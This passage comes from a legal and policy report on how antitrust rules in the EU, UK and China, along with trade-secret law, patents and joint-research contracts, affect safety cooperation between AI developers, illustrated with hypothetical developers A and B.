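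This makes A and B's telephone call legally riskier in Europe. Once B's head of safety mentions moving the launch from March to June, A is exposed to liability even if it says nothing. In its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the Commission advises a company that receives such information to object clearly or report the disclosure to the authorities.

The guidelines also list exchanges of information that the Commission will usually treat as restrictions by object, including exchanges about prices, future sales and future product characteristics that matter to consumers. The Commission took the last of these from its decision on diesel cars. By that standard, A could share its test method and filter design fairly safely, but sharing its launch date would be risky, and its score of 62 out of 100 is a doubtful case. The Commission accepts clean teams and independent intermediaries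 as safeguards.

Public statements can also be risky. In 2016 container shipping lines promised to change how they announced future price increases, after the Commission raised concerns that the announcements helped them coordinate. Hua and Belfield warn that when rivals answer one another's public announcements, regulators may see the exchange as a strategy for reaching a common understanding. The replies to Amodei's essay loosely fit that description, but they were much vaguer than the shipping lines' announcements of specific increases. The private talks between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could be a bigger problem, because a single remark about a launch, at any of their meetings, could trigger the presumption.

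### The research and development exemption

A block exemption is an EU regulation that treats a whole category of agreements as meeting the four conditions. The current one for research and development took effect on July 1, 2023, and expires on June 30, 2035. A joint laboratory would have to satisfy these main requirements:

- Each partner has full access to the final results, and to any of the other's existing know-how that it needs to use them.
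- If the partners compete, they together hold no more than 25% of the market for the products or technologies that the research could improve or replace.
- The partners do not fix prices, limit output or sales, or stop each other from doing research in unrelated fields. They also stay free to do research in the same field once the project ends.

The exemption lasts as long as the research does. If the partners also exploit the results jointly, it continues for seven years after the first sale in the EU.

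A and B would have no trouble sharing the results, since both want the filter. The 25% limit on their combined market share would be harder to meet. If five developers each had 20% of the market, for example, any two would together have 40%. A and B could argue that they do not sell filters, but the Commission would probably look at their share of the market for the models that the filter improves. A small developer might qualify with one partner, but a joint laboratory of all the leading developers would not.

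The limit does not apply during the research if the partners are creating something so new that it competes with no existing product. A model built only to test other models might qualify. In a 2022 draft, the Commission proposed exempting such ventures only if others were running at least three comparable research efforts. It dropped the condition from the final text but can withdraw the exemption from a venture that would leave no effective competition in research.

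If A and B exceed the 25% limit, their laboratory could still be legal, but they would have to assess it themselves under Article 101. Their promise to hold back affected models for eight weeks could do more damage in Europe than under the American NCRPA. A prohibited limit on output removes the European exemption from the whole agreement, whereas the NCRPA would still cover the rest of the laboratory's work. European law is more generous in letting partners give up separate research on the same danger while the project lasts.

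### Fourteen forms of AI cooperation

Shin-Shin Hua is a competition lawyer, and Haydn Belfield studies catastrophic risks at Cambridge. They applied EU case law and guidelines to fourteen forms of cooperation that AI researchers had proposed, and suggested ways to reduce the risk of breaking competition law. They did not investigate whether fear of the law had stopped any company from cooperating. They used the older research exemption and guidelines, but the main principles have not changed.

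| Form of cooperation | Main risk | Recommended change |
|---|---|---|
| Promise to assist a leading rival | An agreement not to compete | Each company decides alone |
| Promise to give away part of enormous profits | Low, unless companies agree to sign together and then limit sales to avoid paying | Sign separately, and give away only a share of profits above the threshold |
| Secure hardware for running AI | Little between AI companies and chipmakers, more if AI companies set a common standard | Open the standard to everyone |
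| Monitoring each other's development | Rivals learn research plans | Use an independent third party |
| Attacking each other's systems to find flaws; sharing incidents | Rivals learn how the technology works | Share the minimum, through a clean team or in anonymous form |
| Reporting the compute used in projects | Reveals a major cost | Let a third party combine the figures |
| Warning rivals before publication or release | Reveals future plans and invites an agreement to delay | Send the material to a standards body that applies fixed criteria |
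| Lending staff | Staff pass on commercial secrets | Confine them to safety work, with training and contractual limits |
| Third-party auditing | The auditor passes secrets between rivals | Keep the auditor independent and open to all developers |
| Rewards for finding bias or safety flaws | Generally low | Limit what a competitor reveals when it reports a flaw |
| Common benchmarks; common audit trails | The standard shuts out rivals | Keep it voluntary, and publish the rules |
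| Norms for publication and release | Companies agree to withhold research | Offer guidance, not bans |

Hua and Belfield consider advance warnings riskier than the other exchanges of information, and the call between A and B was such a warning. They recommend using an independent third party for much of the list, and suggest the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation whose members include large AI companies. They concede that sometimes only a competitor may have the skills to do the checking. That problem has probably grown since 2021, as models have become harder to test.

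### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

Suppose A has promised, as OpenAI has, to stop competing with a rival and assist it, and B is now that rival. Hua and Belfield examine the promise and the assistance separately, because each could break Article 101.

The promise is lawful if A makes it alone. If A persuades B and others to make matching promises, the companies may have formed an agreement not to compete. They could then be liable even if none of them ever assists another. Hua and Belfield therefore advise any company making the promise against contacting its rivals about it.

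A could also keep its promise without involving B, by slowing its own research or moving staff to safety work. But OpenAI's charter refers to "case-by-case agreements", and Article 101 would again apply to an agreement with B. The research exemption probably would not cover that agreement, because B is likely to have a large market share already.

The Commission would then ask whether A could have built the technology alone, how close both companies were to launching and how many serious competitors remained. The charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. By then A may also be close to success, and others may have fallen behind. Hua and Belfield recommend cooperating as early as possible, but nobody can tell that early which company will lead.

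Under Article 101(3), A and B would need evidence that their cooperation made the technology safer and that independent audits would not have made it as safe. They would also have to leave real competitors in the market. The agreement is easier to defend when more competitors remain, but it then does less to stop the race.

Hua and Belfield suggest that A redirect its researchers to safety instead of dismissing them, and contribute skills that B lacks. A could also lend B computing power, but its legal position would be weaker if this left A unable to compete. If B bought A outright, merger law would probably apply. The Commission might also treat the original promises and the later assistance as one continuous infringement, which could mean a larger fine.

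OpenAI has not clearly kept or withdrawn the promise. The charter was still on its website in June 2026, but in April Altman (2026) had set out five new principles in *Our principles* without repeating the promise, as Euronews (2026) also noticed. In its public policy agenda that June, OpenAI (2026) described its work as guided by the new principles. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That leaves room for cooperation, but it is much weaker than a commitment to stop competing, and a rival would be unwise to rely on the charter.

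### European tools for agreements in the public interest

In 2004 the Commission stopped approving agreements in advance, so companies normally judge for themselves whether their agreements meet the four conditions. They can ask for an informal guidance letter if their case raises a new question. In July 2025 the Commission issued two, one on port operators that wanted to buy electric equipment together and the other on carmakers that wanted to negotiate patent licences jointly. A letter would suit A and B's laboratory, which raises new questions and can wait a few months, but it would take too long for an urgent warning. Guidance letters do not bind national courts, although the Commission would not normally fine a company that relied on one in good faith.

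The Commission can also formally declare that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement, if the EU's public interest requires it. National courts could not contradict that decision, but the Commission did not use this power in the power's first twenty years. The European Commission's *Newsroom* reports that officials are revising the regulation that contains the power, so they could make the power more useful.

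The 2023 guidelines also contain a chapter on sustainability agreements, which shows how the Commission might treat safety standards. It is unlikely to object to a sustainability standard if:

- any competitor can help to develop it, and none has to adopt it;
- companies that adopt it can go further;
- they exchange no unnecessary commercial information;
- outsiders can use the standard on fair terms; and
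- it does not significantly raise prices or reduce quality or choice, or the companies have no more than 20% of any affected market.

A minimum set of tests for dangerous models could meet these conditions, and the Commission could adapt those conditions for AI in a page or two. It would have reason to be careful, because a joint effort to make washing powder less harmful to the environment grew into a price cartel, for which the Commission fined Procter & Gamble and Unilever about €315 million in 2011.

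The chapter is less helpful if safety makes AI more expensive, because the Commission counts benefits to society only as far as the affected customers share in them. Suppose developers jointly adopt a filter that costs 50 million European subscribers an extra €10 a year each, or €500 million in total. The filter prevents expected harm worth €3 billion a year, spread evenly over the EU's 450 million people. The subscribers are a ninth of the population, so their share of the benefit is about €333 million, which is less than they pay. The agreement therefore fails, even though its total benefit is six times its cost.

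British law contains a close copy of Article 101, but the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) applies it differently to agreements on climate change. Under guidance it published in October 2023, the CMA counts the benefits of these agreements to all UK consumers, because it considers the threat exceptional. A man-made epidemic would also threaten people whether or not they bought the product, so the same reasoning could extend to AI safety. But a small change in the chance of an epidemic is much harder to value than a tonne of carbon dioxide, and companies could pick whatever estimate made their agreement pass.

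The CMA also invites companies to discuss environmental agreements with it in advance, and does not expect to fine companies that follow its advice. It could fairly easily extend this policy to AI, with technical help from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models.

British ministers have a stronger tool. They can exclude agreements from the prohibition for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy", which comes close to the waiver that Amodei wants. They used this power in March 2020 to let supermarkets coordinate supplies during the pandemic. An order could exempt A and B's eight-week delay, but only from British law.

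### European officials on AI safety cooperation

Amodei wants an American waiver, but Constantin (2026) writes in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that "Europe has nobody to ask". This is too pessimistic because the Commission can issue guidance letters, though none would be a true waiver. Four days after the essay, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen supported slowing down (Euronews, *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026). She said the EU would bring AI companies together to discuss how public authorities could help (Stanciuc, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*, 2026).

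The Commission's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, said in New York the next day that competition in AI reduces risk. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior American official also said enforcers needed to hear more about safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. Von der Leyen's support is compatible with Ribera's view, since public authorities can slow companies down without letting them agree among themselves to slow down. But a developer's lawyers would pay more attention to Ribera, because her department investigates cartels.

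Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, points out that European legislation already requires some of what AI companies might otherwise agree to do. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to evaluate them for serious risks and report serious incidents to regulators. A company does not break Article 101 when legislation leaves it no choice but to act as it does. However, the Act does not require one developer to warn another, so such a warning still needs its own justification.

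### China's Anti-Monopoly Law

China's Anti-Monopoly Law applies to agreements made abroad if they restrict competition in China. OpenAI and Anthropic do not officially offer their models there, which reduces their exposure to the law, but it would clearly cover a pause that included DeepSeek or Alibaba. Article 17 prohibits competitors from agreeing to limit output and, in a separate item, from agreeing to restrict the development of new technology or products. The State Administration for Market Regulation, which enforces the law, can fine a company between 1% and 10% of its previous year's sales for carrying out such an agreement.

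Under Article 20, companies can defend an agreement that improves technology, develops new products or unifies standards, which would suit a joint laboratory or a common test. They can also defend one that serves the public interest, such as by saving energy, protecting the environment or providing disaster relief. Preventing an epidemic could plausibly count too. In all these cases, the companies must also prove that the agreement does not seriously restrict competition and that consumers share the benefit. A short delay to repair a dangerous model might qualify, but a long pause by every leading developer would have trouble meeting the competition requirement, as it would in Europe.

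## Trade secrets and the cost of disclosing safety work

A might prefer to keep its safety findings secret even if every competition authority approved of A and B exchanging them. A spent a year building its filter, and some customers choose A because its filter is better than B's. Secrecy may be the only protection A has for the design. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say that AI companies are turning to trade-secret lawsuits partly because other intellectual property rights protect AI technology poorly.

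### How a company keeps or loses a trade secret

The main US statute on trade secrets is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. The United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) lets almost any technical or business information qualify as a trade secret, unless competitors already know it or could easily discover it lawfully. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) sets very similar conditions, and both laws require the owner to take reasonable care to keep the information secret.

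In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court said that an owner loses a trade secret by telling it to someone who has no duty to keep it secret. A therefore needs B to agree to confidentiality before it describes the filter, and must then follow the agreement's terms itself. Convolve told Seagate and Compaq about a way to make disk drives quieter and faster. Their confidentiality agreement protected what Convolve said aloud only if Convolve confirmed in writing within 20 days that the information was confidential. Convolve did not do this for some of its disclosures, and in 2013 a federal appeals court ruled that it had lost its trade-secret rights in them. A's head of safety could easily forget to send a written confirmation after an urgent call.

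A cannot know in advance exactly how careful it has to be. Its precautions need not be "heroic", according to IPWatchdog's *Definition of a 'Trade Secret' Under the DTSA* (2016), but a defendant can always argue that the owner should have done more. The EU directive does not list which steps are sufficient either, as the law firm Winston & Strawn's *EU Trade Secrets Directive* points out. Cautious lawyers respond by adding approvals, encryption and access logs, all of which slow a warning.

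Every extra recipient also adds risk. Suppose A shares the design with five people at each of four rivals, and each person has a 1% chance of leaking it. The chance that at least one of them leaks it is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. A could sue the person responsible, but could not make the design secret again once it was widely known. Sharing it with fewer people would lower the risk, but would leave fewer people to work on the danger.

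### What safety findings reveal about a model

A can describe a dangerous prompt without giving away much about its business. It is harder to explain why the prompt works, or how to prevent the problem, without revealing how A builds its models:

- Training methods: if the flaw appeared because A rewarded the model for finishing long tasks, B needs to know about the reward to look for the same cause.
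- Model internals: researchers who trace a dangerous answer through the model learn how A designed it.
- Data filters: a list of the biology papers that A removed before training gives clues about the sources it kept.
- Evaluation results: testers who want to know the worst a model can do have to get its best performance out of it, and the same techniques may improve the product.

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), a paper on cooperation between government AI safety institutes, adds that leaked results can point competitors towards research they had not thought promising. It also notes that safety research makes models more reliable, so nobody can cleanly separate safety from capability.

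A company that publishes its safety research might give competitors a commercially valuable method. In 2017, researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind who wanted to make AI do what people intend published a joint paper on training AI systems with people's judgements of the systems' behaviour. The method is now one of the best known in AI. OpenAI later used it to turn its language models into ChatGPT, and competitors used it for their own chatbots. The public benefited from the paper, but a company that made a similar discovery today would have a strong commercial reason to keep it secret.

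### The risk of receiving a secret

B may not want to read A's message at all. Under the United States Code, B can misappropriate a trade secret it did not steal if it uses the secret without consent when it knows, or has reason to know, that it received the information under a duty to keep it secret or limit its use. If the misuse is wilful and malicious, a court can award up to three times the ordinary damages.

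Suppose A's warning describes a filter that reads whole conversations, and B had already begun work on one when the warning arrived. Six months later B releases its filter, and A suspects copying. Independent discovery is lawful, but B now needs records to show that its engineers developed the idea on their own. Lawyers call this problem contamination. It can also happen by accident, as when A sends B the wrong file. If B learns of the mistake before it has relied on the contents, it may be liable for using them. In Europe, a third developer that gets A's design from B can also be liable if it should have known that B had no right to share it.

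A recent appeal slightly improves B's position. Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict* reports that the Ninth Circuit threw out a verdict because the trial judge had wrongly required the defendant to prove that others could lawfully discover the claimed secrets. B would not have to prove that about A's filter, but it would still have to pay lawyers and search its records.

A, by contrast, worries that it would never find out if B broke its promise. B could use A's safety data to train a better product, and the finished model might show no sign of it. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* calls proof of use one of the hardest questions in these cases. Trade-secret law can therefore seem too weak to protect a company that shares a secret, even while the company receiving it sees the law as too dangerous.

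B can reduce its risk by giving an outside lawyer a dated copy of its work before it opens A's message. It can also ask A to describe only the danger at first.

### Arrow's disclosure paradox

The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a buyer cannot judge what information is worth until seeing it, and by then has no need to pay for it. If A wants B to pay for the filter or trade a safety method for it, A has to reveal enough about the filter to interest B but not enough for B to copy it.

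A confidentiality agreement protects A, but B has to sign it before learning whether the secret is any use. B may also have the same idea already, in which case signing brings contamination and no benefit. Suppose the filter would be worth $10 million to B if it turned out to be new and effective, and the legal risk of seeing it would cost B $4 million. If *p* is the chance that the filter is new and effective, B should look only when

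*p* × $10 million > $4 million,

which means that *p* has to exceed 40%. Venture capitalists often refuse to sign confidentiality agreements for much the same reason, since they hear many similar ideas.

The paradox matters less for urgent warnings, which A is not trying to sell, than for a joint laboratory, where each partner wants to know what the other will contribute. A could let B send test prompts to the filter and see which ones it blocks. If usable answers also fall from 62 to 4 on B's own prompts, B learns that the filter works but not how.

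### Staff who move between rivals

A safety researcher who leaves one AI developer for another brings years of experience. This spreads safety knowledge without any agreement between the companies, and California encourages it by refusing to enforce most contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. The EU Trade Secrets Directive likewise gives employers no ground for restricting employees' use of skills they acquired honestly in their normal work.

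But a researcher can take a secret without taking documents. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction for criminal cases, says that information an employee has memorised can be a trade secret, although personal skills are not. Knowing how to look for requests split into harmless steps is probably a skill, while remembering which 62 questions A's unreleased model answered probably isn't. B's safety team might therefore have to stop a new colleague partway through a useful explanation.

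In September 2025, xAI, now SpaceXAI, sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had obtained trade secrets, including source code, through staff it hired from xAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026. She found that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left at about the same time but to no misconduct by OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). xAI tried again, focusing on a presentation that one engineer, Xuechen Li, gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Lin dismissed the case for good on June 15. She wrote that employers routinely ask candidates about past work, and that if she ruled for xAI they would risk liability every time they asked.

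xAI's separate suit against Li, who denies wrongdoing, was still pending in June. It had already produced a remarkably broad order. Reuters' *Musk's xAI wins early order blocking engineer from sharing tech with OpenAI* (2025) reports that Lin temporarily barred Li from any communication about generative AI with OpenAI's staff, suppliers or customers, until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its confidential information. Those words would cover a warning about a dangerous flaw.

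A second dispute shows that companies can sue each other over trade secrets while they are still partners. Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026 over secrets about consumer devices, while the two were building ChatGPT into Apple's products, according to JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI's hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026). Apple wanted forensic inspection of devices, email and work chats, and a search of OpenAI's systems, 9to5Mac reports. OpenAI at first refused both, but in October agreed to copy 14 employees' devices for examination and not to use the disputed secrets, according to Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*. On November 27 OpenAI countersued, accusing Apple of getting its secrets by rehiring a former employee (Claims Journal's *OpenAI Countersues Apple for Stealing Trade Secrets* (2026)). Both companies deny the accusations.

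These cases are weak evidence about safety cooperation. Both concern departing staff, the second is about hardware, and nothing in either suggests that a company held back a safety finding. They do show that AI companies will sue over secrets and that a suit can expose years of internal messages. The ruling for OpenAI would be of limited help to B, because xAI could not connect OpenAI's own conduct to the alleged leaks, whereas a formal safety exchange would leave a record of what B asked for and received.

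### Ways to share without giving up the secret

A good confidentiality agreement prevents many of these problems if A and B sign it before they need it. It can protect spoken information without later confirmation, which would have protected Convolve. It can also let B's engineers use whatever they remember. This protects B from contamination, but A may refuse because good engineers can remember a lot of what they learn. Members of the Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing agreement in 2025, but Felstead found very few public details about how it works, so outsiders cannot tell how the members resolved these issues.

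B could also use a clean room, which separates the people who see a secret from those who build the product. In the 1980s, Phoenix Technologies copied the functions of the basic software in IBM's personal computer this way. One team studied IBM's code and described what it did, and a second team that had never seen the code wrote a new program from the description. This worked for Phoenix because copyright does not protect functions. But a trade secret can be the function itself, so A would have to approve the description before B's second team read it. Clean rooms differ from the "clean teams" that reduce antitrust risk, which keep information away from people who set prices and launch dates.

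A neutral evaluator can test one developer's model and tell another developer only what it needs to know. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that companies already trust financial auditors and potential buyers with sensitive information under strict terms. They propose that a few auditors read the most sensitive material at the developer's offices, and that the board receive the full report and the public a shortened version. Today's evaluators have much less access. They usually work under individually negotiated contracts, and the developer can influence the timing and scope of their work and what they publish. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes leaks by evaluators as unlikely but possible, and argues that wider access would help evaluators catch dangers they now miss.

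Whether the testers come from B or from an independent organisation, A does not have to hand over the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. A can keep them on its own computers and choose how much the testers may do:

| Access | What testers can find out | What A risks revealing |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the finished model | Whether known dangerous prompts work | Little about its methods, though a rival could train a model on the answers |
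| Questions with the filters off | What the model can do if someone gets past the filters | How strong the underlying model is |
| Further training on A's computers | Whether a determined user could remove the safeguards | How the model responds to new training |
| Inspection of the model's internals at A's offices | Why the model gives dangerous answers | Its design and perhaps A's training methods |

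The option in the first row burdens A the least and is the easiest to arrange, but it would not reveal a danger that the filters hide. A's terms of service may also forbid competitors from using its model's answers for their own development.

### Disclosure to governments

A could tell a government about the flaw and let officials warn B. The officials would then know A's secret, and A would want to know who else might see it.

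Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires regulators to protect trade secrets, including source code, and to ask only for information they strictly need. But the EU's trade-secrets directive leaves in place other laws that require or allow authorities to release what companies give them, including rules on public access to documents.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. Developers may redact what they need to in the frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. These rules make reporting safer for the developer that reports but do little to help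 other developers learn from it, because the state's annual summaries are to contain only anonymous, combined information. Readers of a published framework also cannot easily tell whether a redaction hides a valuable method or an embarrassing gap.

Companies have reason to read such promises closely. In the 1984 case, Monsanto gave the US government test data on its pesticides. The Supreme Court held that the government might owe compensation for disclosing data it had promised by law to keep confidential, but not for data that Monsanto submitted knowing the law allowed disclosure. xAI is now making a similar argument that a different California law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, takes the company's trade secrets without compensation. A trial judge refused to suspend the law, and California has asked an appeals court to uphold that decision, according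 to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

TRIPS, the international agreement on intellectual property, has a special rule for test data that governments demand before approving new drugs and farm chemicals. The rule, as quoted in Open Casebook's *Legal framework*, allows disclosure "where necessary to protect the public". Dangerous-capability evaluations have no matching rule. One would be worth writing, because a company could then know in advance when officials might pass a finding to its rivals. Without clear limits, officials could also lose companies' trust. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* warns that companies may tell a safety institute less if it shares too much with its foreign counterparts.

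American law protects an employee at A who reveals a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. It does not protect an employee who tells B, and it may not protect one who tells the government about a dangerous model if nobody has broken the law. European law gives more protection to people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest, but a dangerous flaw is not necessarily wrongdoing.

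### Whether trade-secret protection reduces sharing

Some secrecy makes the public safer. A working method of extracting pathogen instructions should stay secret even if it has no commercial value. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues for keeping some training methods secret too, because they could let malicious groups build powerful models with fewer resources. The same precautions can protect both A's business and the public, so A does not always have to choose between them.

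Trade-secret law can also encourage cooperation. If A could not sue B for breaking a promise of confidence, A could protect its information only by keeping B from seeing it. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argued in 2008 that companies share more when they can rely on the law instead of locks and walls. The EU gave a similar reason for its trade-secret directive, which describes trade secrets as important for exchanging knowledge in joint research.

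The evidence is mixed on whether better protection for trade secrets would increase sharing. In a survey of 537 European companies for the European Commission, published in 2013, about 40% said they would avoid sharing trade secrets for fear of losing confidentiality, which suggests that it would. But the companies were describing their intentions, at a time when the Commission was considering a law that would benefit them.

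Yinghua Li, Yupeng Lin and Liandong Zhang instead measured the behaviour of American companies in a 2018 study. Courts in some states had begun to let employers stop a former employee from taking a job in which the employee would inevitably use the former employer's trade secrets. Because the states changed their rules at different times, the researchers could compare companies that had gained this protection with those that had not. Companies with stronger protection disclosed fewer of their major customers' names in financial reports. This is better evidence of cause and effect than a survey, though customer names are very different from safety research.

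The two findings are compatible. Stronger protection may lead companies to publish less and share more in private. For AI safety, that would help A and B but not university researchers and small developers, who depend on published work.

A third study suggests that the value of a secret sometimes matters more than the law. The economist Eric von Hippel interviewed staff at American steel mini-mills and reported in 1987 that engineers regularly helped their counterparts at rival companies with production problems. They expected help in return, and they withheld knowledge that gave their own company an important advantage. A and B might similarly swap fixes for a flaw they share, while A keeps secret the filter that attracts customers.

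Companies can also use trade secrecy as an excuse for withholding safety information. Software companies once warned that openness about security would harm innovation, but *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) finds that the industry became more open without apparent serious damage. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that AI companies fall so far short of the best possible practice that they could reveal more without giving up valuable secrets. For example, A could publish how long it tested a model, who did the testing and whether the model failed. If A called even those facts trade secrets, its customers would have good reason to suspect it had cut the tests short.

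## Patents, ownership of joint results and contract terms

Developer A could patent its filter instead of keeping it secret. Patent offices usually publish applications 18 months after filing, and developer B could then read the design without signing a confidentiality agreement. But once A had the patent, it could charge B for using the filter or refuse to let B use it.

Publication also helps B less than it might. A may have released several new models by the time the application appears. Some companies tell engineers not to read rivals' patents, because US courts can award up to triple damages for deliberate infringement. US patent law also makes almost no exception for research. In *Madey v. Duke University* (2002), a physicist sued his former university for using his patented laser equipment after he left. A federal appeals court ruled that Duke's non-profit status did not excuse it.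 B's safety team could therefore infringe A's patent just by testing the filter in its own laboratory.

If a developer's filter infringed a patent but was protecting the public, the developer would probably not have to switch it off. Since *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), judges have considered the public interest before ordering anyone to stop using an invention, and they can make the infringer pay a royalty instead.

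### What a joint research agreement has to settle

To settle who owns the joint laboratory's inventions, A and B's contract has to distinguish background rights, which each partner brings to the project, from foreground rights, which the project creates.

| Term | What can go wrong | A workable answer for safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Background rights | A joint invention builds on A's older patent, so B cannot use it without paying A | Each partner licenses whatever the other needs to use the results |
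| Foreground rights | The partners disagree about who may license outsiders | One owner holds the patents, and both partners get permanent free licences |
| Affiliates | B's laboratory has a licence but the parent company that sells the model does not, or a giant rival buys B and gets A's technology | Cover existing parents and subsidiaries, and require consent for a new owner |
| Publication delay | A partner holds up a paper to protect a patent or avoid embarrassment | Allow 30 days for filing a patent application, and no delay for urgent warnings |
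| Exit | A partner leaves and takes away rights that the other's product needs | Licences to finished work continue, but the leaver gets nothing invented later |

Some delay before publication is hard to avoid. US law gives an inventor a year after publishing to apply for a patent, but European law allows almost no such period. A company that wants patents in both places has to file before anyone publishes.

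Partners can also give away rights by accident. A Stanford researcher had agreed to assign future inventions to the university, but while visiting a company to learn a technique, he signed a form that assigned his inventions to the company immediately. In the litigation that led to *Stanford v. Roche* (2011), the company's form prevailed, and Stanford could not enforce its patents against Roche, which had bought the relevant business. An engineer whom one AI developer lends to another could similarly assign inventions to the host by signing a visitor's form.

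### The US rules for joint owners

Unless the joint owners of a US patent agree otherwise by contract, each can use the invention without the others' consent and without paying them. Each can also license it to outsiders and keep the money. Even an owner with a 1% share has the same rights as the others (Harness IP, *Joint Ownership of Patents*, 2020).

Suing an infringer is harder, because all the owners normally have to join. The University of New Mexico's licensing arm sued Intel over patents that it owned jointly with Sandia, which runs a government laboratory. Sandia refused to take part, and the Federal Circuit, an appeals court, held that nobody could force it to. The full court voted six to four against reconsidering the decision, according to the law firm Mintz (2014). Judge Dyk reasoned that an owner who can license anyone without permission must also be free not to sue, while Judge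 Newman objected that this denied the university access to the courts (*STC.UNM v. Intel Corporation*, 2014). A joint owner can agree in advance to give up its right to refuse, so A and B could settle the matter with a sentence in their contract.

One co-owner of a patent can block another's infringement suit. In *Ethicon v. United States Surgical* (1998), the defendant found a man whom the patent should have named as an inventor, and bought a licence from him. He had contributed to only two of the patent's 55 claims, the numbered statements that define what a patent covers. That still made him a joint owner of the whole patent, and the case ended because he refused to join the suit.

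These rules are bad for a company that hopes to profit from a joint patent, but they help a safety method spread, because another developer needs permission from only one owner. British law is less helpful, since a joint owner there needs the others' consent to grant a licence.

### A jointly invented monitoring method

Suppose A's filter reads one conversation at a time, and a criminal gets around it by splitting a dangerous request among several accounts. A and B invent a way to link those accounts:

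1. On February 1, A applies for a patent on its original filter. The application is not yet public.
2. On March 1, A and B sign a written agreement to do research together.
3. In June, one engineer from each company works out the linking method.
4. On September 1, the companies apply for a joint patent.

A's February application could block the joint one. Examiners reject inventions that are obvious in light of earlier applications by other inventors, even if those applications were still secret when the later one was filed. The law makes an exception when the same owner holds both applications, but A owns the first alone and shares the second with B.

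Congress dealt with this problem in the U.S. Congress' *Cooperative Research and Technology Enhancement (CREATE) Act of 2004* (2004). In a 1997 case about toy footballs, an appeals court had held that even a confidential disclosure could count against the recipient's patent, which gave companies a reason not to share designs. The CREATE Act let research partners count as a single owner for this purpose without forming a joint venture. Under the current version, which the USPTO's *Joint Research Agreements* (2024) explains, three conditions apply:

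- The earlier work and the new invention both come from parties to a written research agreement that was in force by the new application's filing date.
- The new invention results from work within the agreement's scope.
- The application names the parties.

A and B meet all three conditions. If they had started work under an oral agreement and signed the contract in October, they would have been too late. The rule also does not protect against work that was already public, such as A's May paper about the filter, although US law separately excuses some of an inventor's own publications from the year before filing. The patent also names both companies, which reveals their collaboration.

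Suppose that A and B each spent $4 million on the method, and that three other developers would each pay up to $3 million for a licence. A single seller could collect $9 million, more than the total cost of $8 million. But A and B can each license the method alone, so a buyer can make them compete until the price is close to zero. The low price would benefit the public, but A and B might not have started the project if they had expected it. If they agree that neither will license the method alone, they can recover their costs, but either can then block a rival from getting it.

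A has a further advantage if the new method uses A's original filter. Joint ownership of the September patent gives B no right to use the February patent, so A could charge B for using an invention that B helped to make. Before the work begins, B should insist on a licence to A's background rights that also covers B's licensees.

### Inventions made with AI

A's engineer might instead have gotten the whole method for catching split requests from an AI model. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court held that only a human can be an inventor under US patent law. The court did not decide how much a human must contribute when AI helps.

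The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment. A human still has to conceive the invention, which means having "a specific, settled idea, a particular solution to the problem at hand". An engineer who specified which signals to compare and how to combine them to catch split requests would have a much better claim to inventorship than one who only had the goal of catching them. When several people work on an invention, the office applies the ordinary tests of joint inventorship to them and ignores the AI.

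B's staff would not be joint inventors merely because B owned the model. Squire Patton Boggs' *New Inventorship Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) says the new approach makes it less likely that the people who built an AI system will count as inventors of what it helps to produce. But if B's engineers also helped to design the monitoring method, A would have to consider whether to name them as inventors, and could lose its patent if it got this wrong. Bloomberg Law's *Inventorship Issue Dooms Railing Patents at Federal Circuit* (2026) reports that in April 2026 an appeals court upheld the loss of a fence company's patents because the company had left out an inventor and could not correct the error.

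The patent office's guidance doesn't bind the courts. A Chinese-language news report, 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), summarises a warning from the law firm Nixon Peabody that judges have yet to rule on it. The firm thinks that a single claim without a human inventor might invalidate an entire patent. It advises companies to save the prompts that show what their staff contributed, and to consider keeping an invention secret if no human clearly made it. This is sensible advice for a company, but it gives developers more reason to hide safety results as AI does more of the research.

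### How much patents matter in practice

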